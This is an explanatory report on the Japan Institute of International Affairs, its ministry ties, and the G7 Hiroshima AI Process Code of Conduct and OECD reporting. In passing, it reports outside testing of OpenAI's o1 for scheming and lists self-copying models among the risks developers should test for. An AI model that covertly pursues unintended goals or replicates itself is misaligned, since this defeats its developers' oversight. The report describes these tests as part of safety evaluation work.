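# The Japan Institute of International Affairs and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

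## The institute and the start of the Hiroshima AI Process

The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) is a Tokyo think tank that works on foreign policy and security. The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process ("the Process") in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to agree on common rules for advanced AI. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year. The European Union also takes part. Governments negotiated the Process. JIIA follows it as an outside observer with unusually good access to Japan's foreign ministry, which also funds much of its research.

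The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that gathers data and writes policy standards, including a 2019 recommendation on AI. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which started in June 2020, brings governments and outside experts together to work on AI in line with that recommendation. The OECD hosts its secretariat. The Hiroshima AI Process has produced soft law, meaning rules that guide behaviour without legal penalties.

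### A foreign-policy institute with diplomats at its head

JIIA was founded in December 1959. Shigeru Yoshida, a former prime minister, pushed for its creation on the model of Chatham House in London and chaired it until 1967. According to JIIA's *About Us*, business leaders, academics, journalists and politicians from the governing and opposition parties backed it. In 1960 it became an incorporated foundation affiliated with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Since 2012 it has been a public interest incorporated foundation.

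Retired diplomats run the institute. Kenichiro Sasae, who joined the foreign ministry in 1974 and rose to be vice minister and then ambassador to the United States, became president in June 2018 and still held the post in October 2026, according to CULCON's *Japan Panel* (2026), a membership list for a Japan–US exchange body. His predecessor, Yoshiji Nogami, had also been vice minister, and JIIA's *History* shows that he was president for nine years. Diplomats have also held the post below the president. Tomiko Ichikawa, who took it in July 2020, had joined the ministry in 1985, as TRENDS Research's *Tomiko Ichikawa* records. Her successor arrived in October 2023 after serving as the ministry's press secretary and, earlier, as head of its disarmament, non-proliferation and science department, according to a JIIA biography.

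Most of the board members come from business. JIIA's *Organization & Executives* lists Motoyuki Oka, from the trading house Sumitomo, as chairman, and directors from Hitachi, Nomura, the large banks and the Yomiuri newspaper group. The councillors include former vice ministers of defence, finance and communications, who were senior civil servants.

The Center for Disarmament, Science and Technology has the remit closest to AI of the research units that JIIA lists, though most of its work concerns nuclear weapons. Since 2002 it has helped to run Japan's part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, under contract to the foreign ministry, and it writes an annual report on nuclear disarmament for Hiroshima prefecture. In JIIA's annual report for fiscal 2023, *2023（令和 5）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2024), the center includes weapons that use AI among the new problems for international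 security, along with quantum technology, cyberspace and outer space. The Hiroshima AI Process, by contrast, deals mainly with how companies build and release civilian systems.

JIIA's directorate for research and programmes does the general foreign-policy work, and its Center for Territory and History studies Japan's borders and past and publicises the findings. JIIA is also the Japanese secretariat for two Asia-Pacific networks, one on security and one on economics. *2025（令和 7）年度 事業報告及び付属明細書* (2026), JIIA's annual report for fiscal 2025, describes two newer ventures that run on private money. The JIIA Platform brings together company staff, officials and academics to draft a "national strategy" over three years. The Center for Global Outreach, which opened in October 2025 under a former ambassador to Vietnam, publishes mainly in English.

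JIIA's oldest publication is the journal *Kokusai Mondai* (International Affairs), which began in 1960 and now appears six times a year. The institute also issues short Strategic Comments on current events, Research Reports from its study groups, and an annual volume, now called *Strategic Outlook*. The annual volume and the institute's public conference, the Tokyo Global Dialogue, both began in 2019. In fiscal 2025, JIIA published 23 Strategic Comments in Japanese and 16 in English, and held 66 meetings with foreign think tanks.

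Of these publications, only the annual volume comes close to stating JIIA's own position. JIIA described the 2023 edition as setting out the institute's view. Chansoria (2022), a JIIA policy brief on Japanese diplomacy in the 1960s, has a standard disclaimer that the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the institute's position. A fellow's article on AI is therefore evidence of what someone at JIIA thinks.

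### What the ministry pays for and what it asks for

Japan's foreign ministry subsidised three JIIA research projects for fiscal 2023 to 2025 (the Japanese fiscal year starts in April). The largest covered security risks in Asia and Oceania, the second economic security, and the third how domestic politics in the United States, China, Russia and South Korea affects the international order. In fiscal 2024 the ministry paid JIIA about 91.9 million, 46.7 million and 46.7 million yen under this programme, a total of roughly 185 million yen. That was about three-fifths of what the public-interest foundations on the ministry's list received from it.

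A separate grant for research on territory, sovereignty and history was much larger, at 488.9 million yen. It rose to 507.4 million yen in fiscal 2025, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's list of grants for the first half of that year, *補助金等の交付に係る情報（令和７年度上半期）*. JIIA also receives income from research contracts, membership fees, donations and sales, so these sums are not enough to calculate the ministry's share of its total income.

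The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金（発展型総合事業）交付要綱* (2015) sets the rules for the research subsidy. Under these rules, the money should improve the ability of Japanese institutes to gather, analyse and publicise information and to propose policy, and in that way strengthen Japan's diplomacy and advance its national interest. A committee of outside experts grades the projects every year. One criterion, given in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *２０２３（令和５）年度外交安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 中間評価*, is whether the institute spread Japan's arguments abroad quickly and actively enough to help form international opinion. In its first year, JIIA's security project got a B on this criterion and a B for the novelty and policy value of its research.

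JIIA's annual report for fiscal 2023 describes how the ministry's interests enter the work. Right after the ministry approved the security project, JIIA held hearings with its officials, and only then started in earnest. The officials had requests for the separate study groups:

- They wanted the North Korea group to avoid sensationalism, explain the situation as Pyongyang sees it, and then say concretely what Japan should do.
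- They asked the group on China and the seas to analyse the logic of China's behaviour abroad. JIIA responded by inviting a specialist on South Asia, where China's presence is growing.
- They told the group on "new domains", which covered space, cyberspace and emerging technologies including AI, to define its subject more sharply. It put cyber and space risks first and fitted the other new risks around them.

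The last of these, the new-domains group, matters most for AI. It studied how AI affects security and possible responses, including regulation, but as one of its remaining topics. Ministry officials had also shown strong interest in disinformation, and the group invited a former member of Taiwan's cybersecurity agency to talk about Chinese information operations. By fiscal 2025, JIIA no longer listed the new-domains group but did list a group on advanced technology and security under its economic-security project.

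JIIA planned to repeat the hearings every year. Outside the hearings, Sasae exchanged views with the ministry's most senior officials, and other JIIA staff talked with officials at every level from bureau head to desk officer. Ministry staff, some joining online from embassies, attended the project's study groups as observers 265 times in its first year, according to *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書*, the results report JIIA filed with the ministry.

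JIIA has very good access to Japanese officials. The prime minister and the foreign minister both spoke at its conference in fiscal 2023. Its researchers can learn what worries officials before they say so in public, and can share findings with the people who might use them. Foreign think tanks also benefit, since a meeting with JIIA is a fair guide to official Japanese thinking.

Any loss of independence is harder to measure. The evidence in JIIA's reports concerns only the choice of topics and the angle of approach, and includes no case of an official altering a conclusion. There is also some evidence of independence. In a simulated war over Taiwan, a study group tested the "counterstrike" capability that Japan is acquiring to hit targets on enemy territory. It found that the capability would strengthen Japan's defences but could also set off nuclear escalation, an inconvenient result for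 the government. JIIA published a summary of the exercise and kept the detailed report private.

Still, the ministry's influence over JIIA's agenda matters. JIIA acknowledged that it had held one public webinar at the ministry's request, apparently the one on economic coercion in November 2023, and wrote that it wanted to act more on its own initiative in future. An institute in this position can easily explain a Japanese diplomatic project but would find it more awkward to call one a failure, so readers should probably discount its praise of government initiatives a little.

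JIIA does not treat the two roles as conflicting. It calls itself "private, nonpartisan", and its articles of incorporation commit it both to examining Japan's foreign policy scientifically and to "shaping world opinion favorably toward Japan". An older self-description, preserved in Asia WWW Monitor's *Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA)* (2010), presented the institute as academically independent, affiliated with the ministry, and a source of "authoritative interpretations of Japanese foreign policy". The reference-book entry *Japan Institute of International Affairs* (Turner, 2011) uses nearly the same wording on independence and affiliation, so it appears to repeat JIIA's account and adds little outside confirmation. The arrangement is set to continue, because the ministry has approved subsidies for five more JIIA projects from fiscal 2026.

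### The Process from May to December 2023

JIIA is close to the foreign ministry, but the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Digital Agency and the economy ministry set up the working group that did the detailed work on the Process. 上河辺 describes the group's origin in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, an account of the Process's first months for JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that works on digital policy. This arrangement may partly explain why JIIA, despite its contacts, has written more about AI as a security problem than about the Process.

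The main steps in 2023 were these:

- **30 April:** The G7's digital and technology ministers, meeting in Takasaki, planned a forum for talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). They also adopted an action plan to make their countries' approaches to AI governance "interoperable", so that different national rules can work together.
- **20 May:** The leaders, at their summit in Hiroshima, instructed ministers to create the Process within the year, through a G7 working group and in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI.
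- **30 May:** Japan set up the working group, which met the next day and again on 5 July.
- **7 September:** Ministers met by video, agreed on the main areas of concern, and called for international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems, the Process's term for the most capable models and the generative systems built on them.
- **30 October:** The G7 leaders issued a statement welcoming the Guiding Principles for those developers and the Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of actions for the same organisations.
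- **December:** The G7 agreed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which contains the Code of Conduct and a version of the Guiding Principles that now applies to everyone who builds or uses AI. The leaders endorsed it on 6 December.

The September list of concerns came from a questionnaire that Japan sent to the other G7 members in June. The OECD analysed the answers. Every respondent named disinformation and the resulting manipulation of opinion as a risk of generative AI, and most also named threats to privacy and infringement of intellectual property. Ministers then added transparency, fairness, and security and safety. The list reflected the concerns of a few rich governments in the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old. Countries outside the G7 had no organised way to associate themselves with the process until May 2024, when Japan launched the Friends Group of supporters.

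The Government of Japan calls the result of the Hiroshima AI Process the world's first international framework of its kind. The OECD had already adopted its AI recommendation in 2019, and the G20, a larger group that includes China and India, took non-binding principles from it the same year. The claim is therefore easier to defend if it refers to generative AI and to a package with specific actions for developers.

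### Why Japan looked for common ground

In 2023 the G7 members were taking different approaches to governing AI. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, a binding law with fines. The United States relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies and on executive action. Japan relied on guidelines that several ministries had been writing since 2016. None of the three was likely to give up its system for another's.

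Soft law offered a way around this because a government can endorse a list of good practices without changing its statutes, and a developer can follow one list in several markets while obeying whatever law applies in each. This was presumably the aim of the ministers' April plan for interoperability. The Japanese government acknowledges that the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could accept it. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, thought it an achievement that the Code of Conduct was as specific as it was, giving examples of risks and mentioning technology for identifying AI-generated content.

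Matsuo also gave the clearest statement of the motive. He said Japan tends to be positive about developing and using AI but works actively on safety, which puts it in "the middle ground" between those who promote AI and those who lean toward regulation. Such a country gains from a compromise because the result is close to its existing policy. Matsuo was advising the government and speaking in its own publication, so this is the official case at its most favourable, but it fits Japan's earlier conduct. At a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016, Japan's communications minister had already proposed international guidelines for AI research and development, and in 2019 Japan took its "human-centred" AI principles to the G20 while holding the presidency. Japan was chair again for the Hiroshima summit, when other leaders had started to care about the subject.

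Speed also mattered. Matsuo stressed that the framework took only seven months, which was fast compared with work on a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with members across the continent, had set up a committee on AI in 2019 and in late 2023 was still drafting a convention that it hoped to adopt the following May. The convention would require the countries that joined it to act through their own legal systems. The Process required much less and could finish within Japan's year as G7 president.

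Japan's interest is also commercial. In *AI Diplomacy*, a page it updated in 2026, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan says that AI now directly influences national power, and it sets the global expansion of Japan's AI business beside the goal of safe and trustworthy AI. Rules that foreign governments recognise and that Japanese companies are already comfortable with would serve both aims. The page describes current policy, so it is uncertain how much the commercial interest mattered in 2023.

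## What the institute has published and hosted on AI

JIIA has discussed the Process by name in its annual volumes for 2023 and 2025, but it does not appear to have published a paper devoted to the Process. Most of its work on AI deals with weapons, disinformation and competition over technology. Some of this work carries the institute's authority, some gives one researcher's opinion, and some only summarises what guests said at an event.

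### The study group on new domains

Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy, chaired the "new domains" study group, which focused more on cyberspace and outer space than on AI. According to JIIA's summary of the group's first year, fiscal 2023, Jun Osawa spoke on Japan's security strategy and disinformation, with examples from Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Mihoko Matsubara spoke on what Russia's war means for Taiwan and Japan, Yasuhito Fukushima on the security risks of commercial space activity, and Jun Nagashima on space and climate change. None of these talks had AI as its main subject, and the summary contains no findings on AI's risks or their regulation.

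Suzuki also spoke at JIIA's November 2023 webinar on economic coercion, which touched on how governments should control emerging technologies. More than 250 people signed up. None of the six issues of JIIA's journal, *Kokusai Mondai*, in fiscal 2023 had AI as its theme, although the G7 was negotiating the Process that year.

According to JIIA's annual report for fiscal 2024, *2024（令和6）年度事業報告及び付属明細書* (2025), the institute later renamed the group "Advanced Technology and Security" and moved it into the economic-security project, as part of a reshuffle to match study groups to each project's aims. JIIA told the foreign ministry that the project covers civilian and public uses of advanced technology, as well as technology with both civilian and military uses. The move nominally brings the group closer to the subject of the Process, but its purpose is still to find Japan's strengths and weaknesses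 in an age of competition between states, rather than to work out how a company should test a model before releasing it.

The group on China and the seas also discussed AI, specifically the generative AI systems used in China, which refuse to answer some questions for political reasons and give political answers to others.

### The 2023 annual volume on the Process

JIIA's *Strategic Annual Report 2023*, published in February 2024, contains the longer of the two passages on the Process. Its chapter on international cooperation describes the Process as a G7 effort to discuss the effects of generative AI and find principles for using it responsibly. The passage focuses most on interoperability, including each country's freedom to choose between laws and non-binding guidelines.

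The chapter then describes the role of ordinary users in the Comprehensive Policy Framework of December 2023. Under the framework, they should improve their digital literacy so that they understand the risks of AI, and report defects and malfunctions to the relevant parties. For this reason, JIIA calls the framework the world's first comprehensive guideline aimed at users as well as developers. JIIA also wants countries outside the G7 to adopt it.

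Since JIIA presented the 2023 volume as its own view, that sentence is the nearest thing to an official JIIA position on the Process, but it offers little detail. The chapter does not specify which countries should adopt the framework or what might persuade them, and it does not address whether companies will follow rules that carry no penalty.

The surrounding pages place the Process in a contest between the United States and Europe over whose rules will become the international standard. The European Union's proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of global sales, whereas the United States had promises from 15 large companies. According to JIIA, China was the first major country to enact full rules on generative AI, and those rules in effect kept American products out. Britain, which did not want to rush into regulation, hosted the AI Safety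 Summit in November 2023 and got China to sign the summit's declaration. JIIA does not say whether binding or voluntary rules work better, nor does it argue that the Process could settle the contest.

The chapter says the Japanese government would "finally" start studying how to make developers and providers comply with its guidelines, with legislation as one option. "Finally" sounds impatient, though that may only reflect the translation.

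JIIA thought rules for generative AI were urgent, but that the outlook for agreeing on them at the UN was "not bright". It also expected less rule-making from the G20, whose members differ too much and whose recent chairs have put development first. Governments were turning to smaller groups instead. A G7 text that other countries can take up later fits this view well, but JIIA does not make this connection.

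The fifth Tokyo Global Dialogue accompanied the volume and shared its theme, a world in turmoil. JIIA counted 28 speakers, 360 in-person attendances and 1,661 online registrations. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who had hosted the Hiroshima summit, and Foreign Minister Yoko Kamikawa spoke, and JIIA was pleased that their presence showed the event's link with policy. Anything Kishida said there about AI was the government's position, not necessarily the institute's.

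### Signed chapters in the 2025 edition

In the next edition, *Strategic Outlook 2025* (2025), JIIA's president, Sasae, writes that the institute now encourages individual researchers to give their own views and recommendations where possible. The chapters are signed and dated, so the second passage on the Process can be attributed to the research fellow Yuichi Yoshida, whose chapter on AI and unmanned systems is dated 29 November 2024.

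Yoshida examines what happens as more armies and police forces acquire these tools. Ukraine has achieved a lot at low cost by combining AI-based support systems with adapted commercial drones, and governments in South-East Asia and Africa have noticed. In Gaza, Israel has reportedly used systems that recognise targets and carry out attacks automatically. Yoshida warns that if others do the same, more attacks could hit the wrong target and kill civilians. Cheap surveillance could help a poor country guard its borders, but where soldiers also do police work, an authoritarian government could use the same equipment against its own people.

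Yoshida discusses the Process in only one recommendation. When Japan and others help countries in the Global South build AI infrastructure, he writes, they should use "initiatives such as the Hiroshima AI Process" to promote ethical use, through mechanisms that protect privacy and ensure accountability. His other recommendations are for the military: rules and operating concepts for drones, a review of the Radio Act (which limits the performance of drones and the power of equipment to stop them), and joint development with allies.

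The Process only partly addresses the problem Yoshida describes. The Code of Conduct is written for developers, mostly companies with civilian customers, and a government that buys surveillance equipment and misuses it may not be a developer at all. The Guiding Principles also cover users, but they are voluntary, and a repressive government has little reason to follow them. Yoshida's advice works better for Japan as a donor. Japan could, for example, prefer suppliers that follow the Code or attach privacy safeguards to its aid, though Yoshida does not discuss these options.

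The chapter on disinformation, by the research fellow Kyoko Kuwahara, does not mention the Process, though it seems the most likely chapter to do so given the G7's concern about disinformation in 2023. Kuwahara cites figures from Sumsub, an identity-verification company, which reported that the number of deepfakes in circulation rose tenfold worldwide between 2022 and 2023, and by 2,800% in Japan. Sumsub has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, and a percentage means little without the starting number, but an increase is plausible.

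Kuwahara wants Japan to replace its "whack-a-mole" habit of refuting false stories one by one with "prebunking", which means preparing people for false claims before they meet them. For instance, Japan could study how rumours spread in past earthquakes and other disasters and use the results before elections. She looks for help from civil-society groups in Taiwan and from the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, through which members coordinate their responses to threats to democracy.

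This security specialist's answer treats disinformation largely as something hostile governments do, and tries to make society harder to fool. The Hiroshima Process starts with the companies whose models produce fake videos, and asks them to make AI-generated content identifiable. A government could reasonably want both approaches.

Two other chapters of the JIIA volume are relevant to AI governance without mentioning the Process:

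- **Yoshiaki Takayama** writes about AI as a prize in economic competition. He expects a fierce race for the processors and high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI needs, and tighter controls on exports, investment and research. He wants Japan to lead international rule-making, but on reconciling free trade with economic security.
- **Masafumi Ishii**, who runs the JIIA Platform, asks how the G7 can win support from the Global South without becoming as slow as the G20. His answer is to keep the membership small and create "Permanent Outreach Partners", among them India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia. The Process has the same difficulty, since a small club wrote the rules and now wants others to accept them.

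### The AI session of January 2025

The sixth Tokyo Global Dialogue, held on 29 and 30 January 2025, included a session on AI and international peace and security. JIIA's *The 6th Tokyo Global Dialogue Event Report* (2025) summarises the discussion without attributing remarks to individual speakers. The conference's guests included Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, Vipin Narang, a professor of nuclear security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ren Ito, a co-founder of the company Sakana AI, but the report does not list who sat on which panel. The summary gives the panel's views as JIIA recorded them, and JIIA does not adopt them as its own.

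The panel first concluded that AI would not give one country a lasting military advantage. It argued that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, both developed new technologies quickly, which often put one side ahead in some respect but rarely upset the strategic balance by itself. The panel expected that, as AI spreads, any dominance would fade in the same way.

The precedent of those earlier technologies holds for AI if rivals can copy or buy what the leader has within a few years, before the leader has gained an irreversible advantage. Even if it holds, it is a poor guide to the effect on third countries, because a balance between two superpowers does not reassure a state that has neither side's weapons. The panel recognized part of this problem, warning that big advances in targeting and in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance could widen the gap between "haves"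 and "have-nots" and make the world less safe.

Participants agreed more on human control. They recognised that people must stay involved when armed forces use AI, above all in the operation of nuclear weapons. They wanted to get the most out of AI but agreed that monitoring and control to keep people safe should come first. JIIA's summary does not specify what being "involved" would require. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds is at least formally involved, as is one who has an hour and independent information.

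Finally, the panel said that UN members outside the major powers are not adept at using AI and other new technologies, so they see more risk than opportunity in them. It therefore considered an inclusive multilateral forum essential for sharing different perspectives. The G7 wrote the Process's rules without such broad participation. The Friends Group had since brought in more supporters, but JIIA's summary mentions neither the group nor the Process. The omission is understandable in a session about war, since the forum the panel wanted would have to discuss military uses.

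According to JIIA's annual report, many people in the audience said afterwards that they better understood AI's role in international security.

### The seminar with the UN's disarmament researchers

In May 2025 JIIA held a seminar on how the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) could help govern new technologies. JIIA's summary, *International Seminar*, lists the speakers: Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director; Shorna-Kay Richards, Jamaica's ambassador to Japan and chair of UNIDIR's board; and Mitsuru Kitano, a former Japanese ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna. Nobumasa Akiyama, who directs JIIA's disarmament center, moderated. He opened by saying that technology was advancing faster than regulation and could spiral out of control. The summary attributes no other remarks to anyone from JIIA.

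Geiss described three trends. The first is the development of drones from crude devices into standard weapons in about ten years. People still steer most of them, but armies want more autonomy. The danger is greatest if the machines begin to choose and attack targets themselves, and the UN secretary-general has proposed a treaty by 2026 to prohibit algorithms from making life-and-death decisions. The second trend is the use of AI in military decision-making. Geiss described a chain in which drones and satellites send battlefield data to a data centre, where an AI system analyses it and decides to attack without human involvement. The third is a conflict over access to new technology. Many states want to share its benefits, while others restrict exports to keep it from competitors. He also thought that international law gives electricity grids and public transport too little protection against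 these technologies.

Participants in the discussion said the obstacles to a treaty on autonomous weapons were more political than technical, because states do not trust one another to comply. The approach under negotiation would ban weapons that cannot meet the requirements of humanitarian law and regulate the rest more flexibly.

The remark most relevant to the Process was that soft law, though non-binding, can become influential and even binding in effect if it has strong political support. Supporters of the Hiroshima rules must hope for roughly this. But the participants were less hopeful when they compared AI with arms control, which made progress when rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union felt a shared urgency. They saw no such convergence today, and thought AI was harder to regulate because it is an enabling technology with many uses and not a weapon in itself.

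That obstacle is smaller for the Process, which needs the cooperation of companies and of governments that are mostly friendly to one another. A weapons treaty requires rivals to give up something they may want in a war. The seminar's summary does not include this comparison or mention the Process.

### From crisis management to supply chains

On 21 October 2025 JIIA's disarmament center and Hitotsubashi University held a public symposium on AI in crisis management. The programme in JIIA's *AI-enabled Crisis Computing* (2025) lists talks on monitoring social media during disasters, on humanitarian aid and on negotiating access to conflict zones. Akiyama spoke about nuclear non-proliferation, and the programme lists no talk on the Hiroshima AI Process.

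*Strategic Outlook 2026*, which covers events up to the end of 2025, has no chapter on AI. AI appears mainly in Takayama's chapter on economic security, as something that states compete over. He describes Pax Silica, a group including Japan that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and computing equipment needed for AI. He takes it as a sign that Washington is turning away from older international frameworks and building new ones, and advises Japan to be flexible about its partners.

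In his foreword to the same JIIA volume, Sasae urges Japan to take an active part in global governance and international rule-making. His examples are reform of the World Trade Organization, a larger trans-Pacific trade agreement, and a replacement for the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. He lists the rapid advance of AI among the threats facing the world, but none of his examples concerns rules for AI developers.

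## The Code of Conduct and the company reports

The breadth that JIIA praised in the Comprehensive Policy Framework comes from the Guiding Principles. The G7 wrote the Code of Conduct only for developers, and the reports that companies now publish through the OECD describe how they apply the Code.

### Two texts with the same eleven headings

In October 2023, the G7 issued eleven one-sentence principles for AI developers. Its two-page *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extends them to anyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses an advanced AI system, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The qualification matters because an office worker using a chatbot cannot secure a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy). The G7 also added a twelfth principle that such a worker can follow, on improving digital literacy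 and sharing information about new risks.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats the eleven sentences as headings and puts guidance under each. It is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", which can be companies, universities, charities or public bodies. The G7 gave foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI as examples of these systems, but did not define "most advanced".

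Grouped by purpose, the eleven actions are these:

- **Testing and risk reduction (Actions 1 and 2).** Developers should find, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with both their own testers and independent ones. After release they should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, for example by rewarding outsiders who report flaws.
- **Disclosure (Actions 3, 4 and 5).** They should publish a report on each significant new release, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests. They should also share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments and researchers, and publish their policies on risk and privacy.
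- **Security (Action 6).** They should protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data from theft, including theft by their own staff.
- **Content labelling (Action 7).** Where it is technically feasible, they should use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The hidden data should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.
- **Research (Actions 8 and 9).** They should give priority to research that reduces risks, and to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
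- **Standards (Action 10).** They should help to write international technical standards and use them where appropriate.
- **Data (Action 11).** They should manage the quality of training data to limit harmful bias, and safeguard personal data and copyright.

Under Action 1, organisations "commit" to pay attention to a list of named dangers, whereas the G7 only "encourages" them to act on standards and copyright. The preamble also rules out some systems, including those that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but leaves open who would decide which systems these are. The G7 presented the whole text as a stopgap while governments work on more lasting or more detailed rules.

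### How an organisation reports

In the Code the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply it. Under Italy's presidency in 2024 it gave the job to the OECD, which ran a pilot that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The OECD set out the procedure in its guidance for participants:

1. The organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. Companies based in China therefore cannot take part.
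2. It answers every question in an online form and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
3. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the practices any good.
4. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organisation, with its logo, under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the organisation complies with the Code.
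5. The organisation reports again within twelve months. The OECD may remove it from the list if it does not, or if its answers turn out to be false or its conduct does not match them.

The last rule is the closest thing the system has to a sanction. The OECD does not look for false answers, so enforcing the rule depends on a journalist, a regulator or a former employee finding one.

The first form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had seven sections: risk identification, risk management, transparency, governance and incidents, content labelling, safety research, and benefits to society. Each section listed the Code actions it covered. Most of the questions were open-ended, and the OECD set no page limit.

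On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced this form with version 2.0. Organisations now state whether they develop models, build applications on other people's models, or use AI systems, and the form marks which questions are relevant to each role. Many questions have tick-boxes followed by a written answer. New questions cover AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. For example, organisations must state whether they limit the tools an agent can use and whether a person can interrupt it.

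### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. By December that year, 24 organisations from eight countries had reported, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The Indian company Infosys became the 25th on 29 December.

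By 30 November 2026 the OECD's public list had grown to 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026. They came from 44 organisations in 11 countries. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, after the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris during France's G7 presidency. Japanese organisations submitted eight of the 2026 reports and US organisations seven.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first year reported again in 2026, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The other nine had let more than twelve months pass without reporting again. They included Amazon and SoftBank, although the OECD (2026) had announced at the launch of version 2.0 that both were among more than 50 organisations pledging to use it. The French developer Mistral AI had made the same pledge but was also missing from the list of reporting organisations. Meta and xAI had never reported.

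Many of the newcomers are small consultancies or organisations that mainly use AI, such as RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Cohere, from Canada, is the clearest example of a newcomer that trains large general-purpose models. The number of reports has more than doubled, but coverage of the developers the G7 wrote the Code for has improved much less.

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found widespread use of adversarial testing and of AI tools that help people examine model behaviour. Larger technology firms tended to describe more advanced practices. Firms wrote the reports about themselves, so part of that difference may come from large firms having more staff to write them. In late 2026 the OECD began publishing findings from version 2.0, including a post on AI agents, *Governing agentic AI*.

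### From Action 1 to OpenAI's answer

Under Action 1, developers should test their systems for risks in secure environments at several checkpoints, especially before putting them on the market, and keep records of the tests. One method the G7 names is red-teaming, in which people attack or try to trick a system to expose its faults. The aim is that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks".

The dangers the G7 says testers should consider include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity. The G7 sets no pass mark for any of them and does not define "unreasonable".

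The OECD turned this into several questions in the first questionnaire. It asked how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" (question 1a), how it tests whether a model is fit to leave development (1c), and how the results affect what it does next (2b). A company thus supplied its own definition of unreasonable risk and described how it avoided such risk.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1a with the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. Under the framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in a risk category needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

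OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o before launch. They had access to successive versions for several months. Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, tested a later model, o1. METR examined how well it could work autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo looked for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In reply to question 2b, OpenAI wrote that findings from such testing often lead it to refine a model's instructions, retrain it or add safeguards to the product.

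The answers are useful, and a reader can compare the GPT-4o figures with the longer document OpenAI published about that model. But they do not include how many serious faults the testers found, how many remained at launch, whether OpenAI had ever held a model back, or who makes the final decision. They also omit the G7's chain-reaction risk. When asked separately about systemic risks, OpenAI wrote about child safety, elections, research on AI's effects and its work with governments.

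Anthropic filed on the same day. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1c with a single sentence referring readers to a section of the company's website, and most of its other answers do the same. The website may well contain as much as OpenAI wrote, but Anthropic can edit it at any time, so in a year or two it will be hard to establish what the company was telling the public in April 2025.

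The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* fills some of these gaps. Organisations must describe who has authority to release a system, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place. They must also explain at what threshold they consider a severe risk unreasonable, though they still choose that threshold themselves.

### The dispute over voluntary rules

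The Code is voluntary, and a company that ignores it loses little more than the display of its logo on an OECD web page. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations that had helped to design the reporting framework, fewer than half had filed a report.

The usual defence of this flexibility is that it serves interoperability, the ministers' aim since April 2023. Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University make this case most fully. They published it first in *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, and then in a journal article, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025). They compared the Code with the policies of Canada, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a large overlap with each.

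They argue that the Code can gain force in two ways. First, companies may adopt it as good practice or write it into contracts, and courts may consult it when deciding whether a developer was careless. Second, governments can refer to it or copy its content in their own rules. A developer would then face similar demands in each market.

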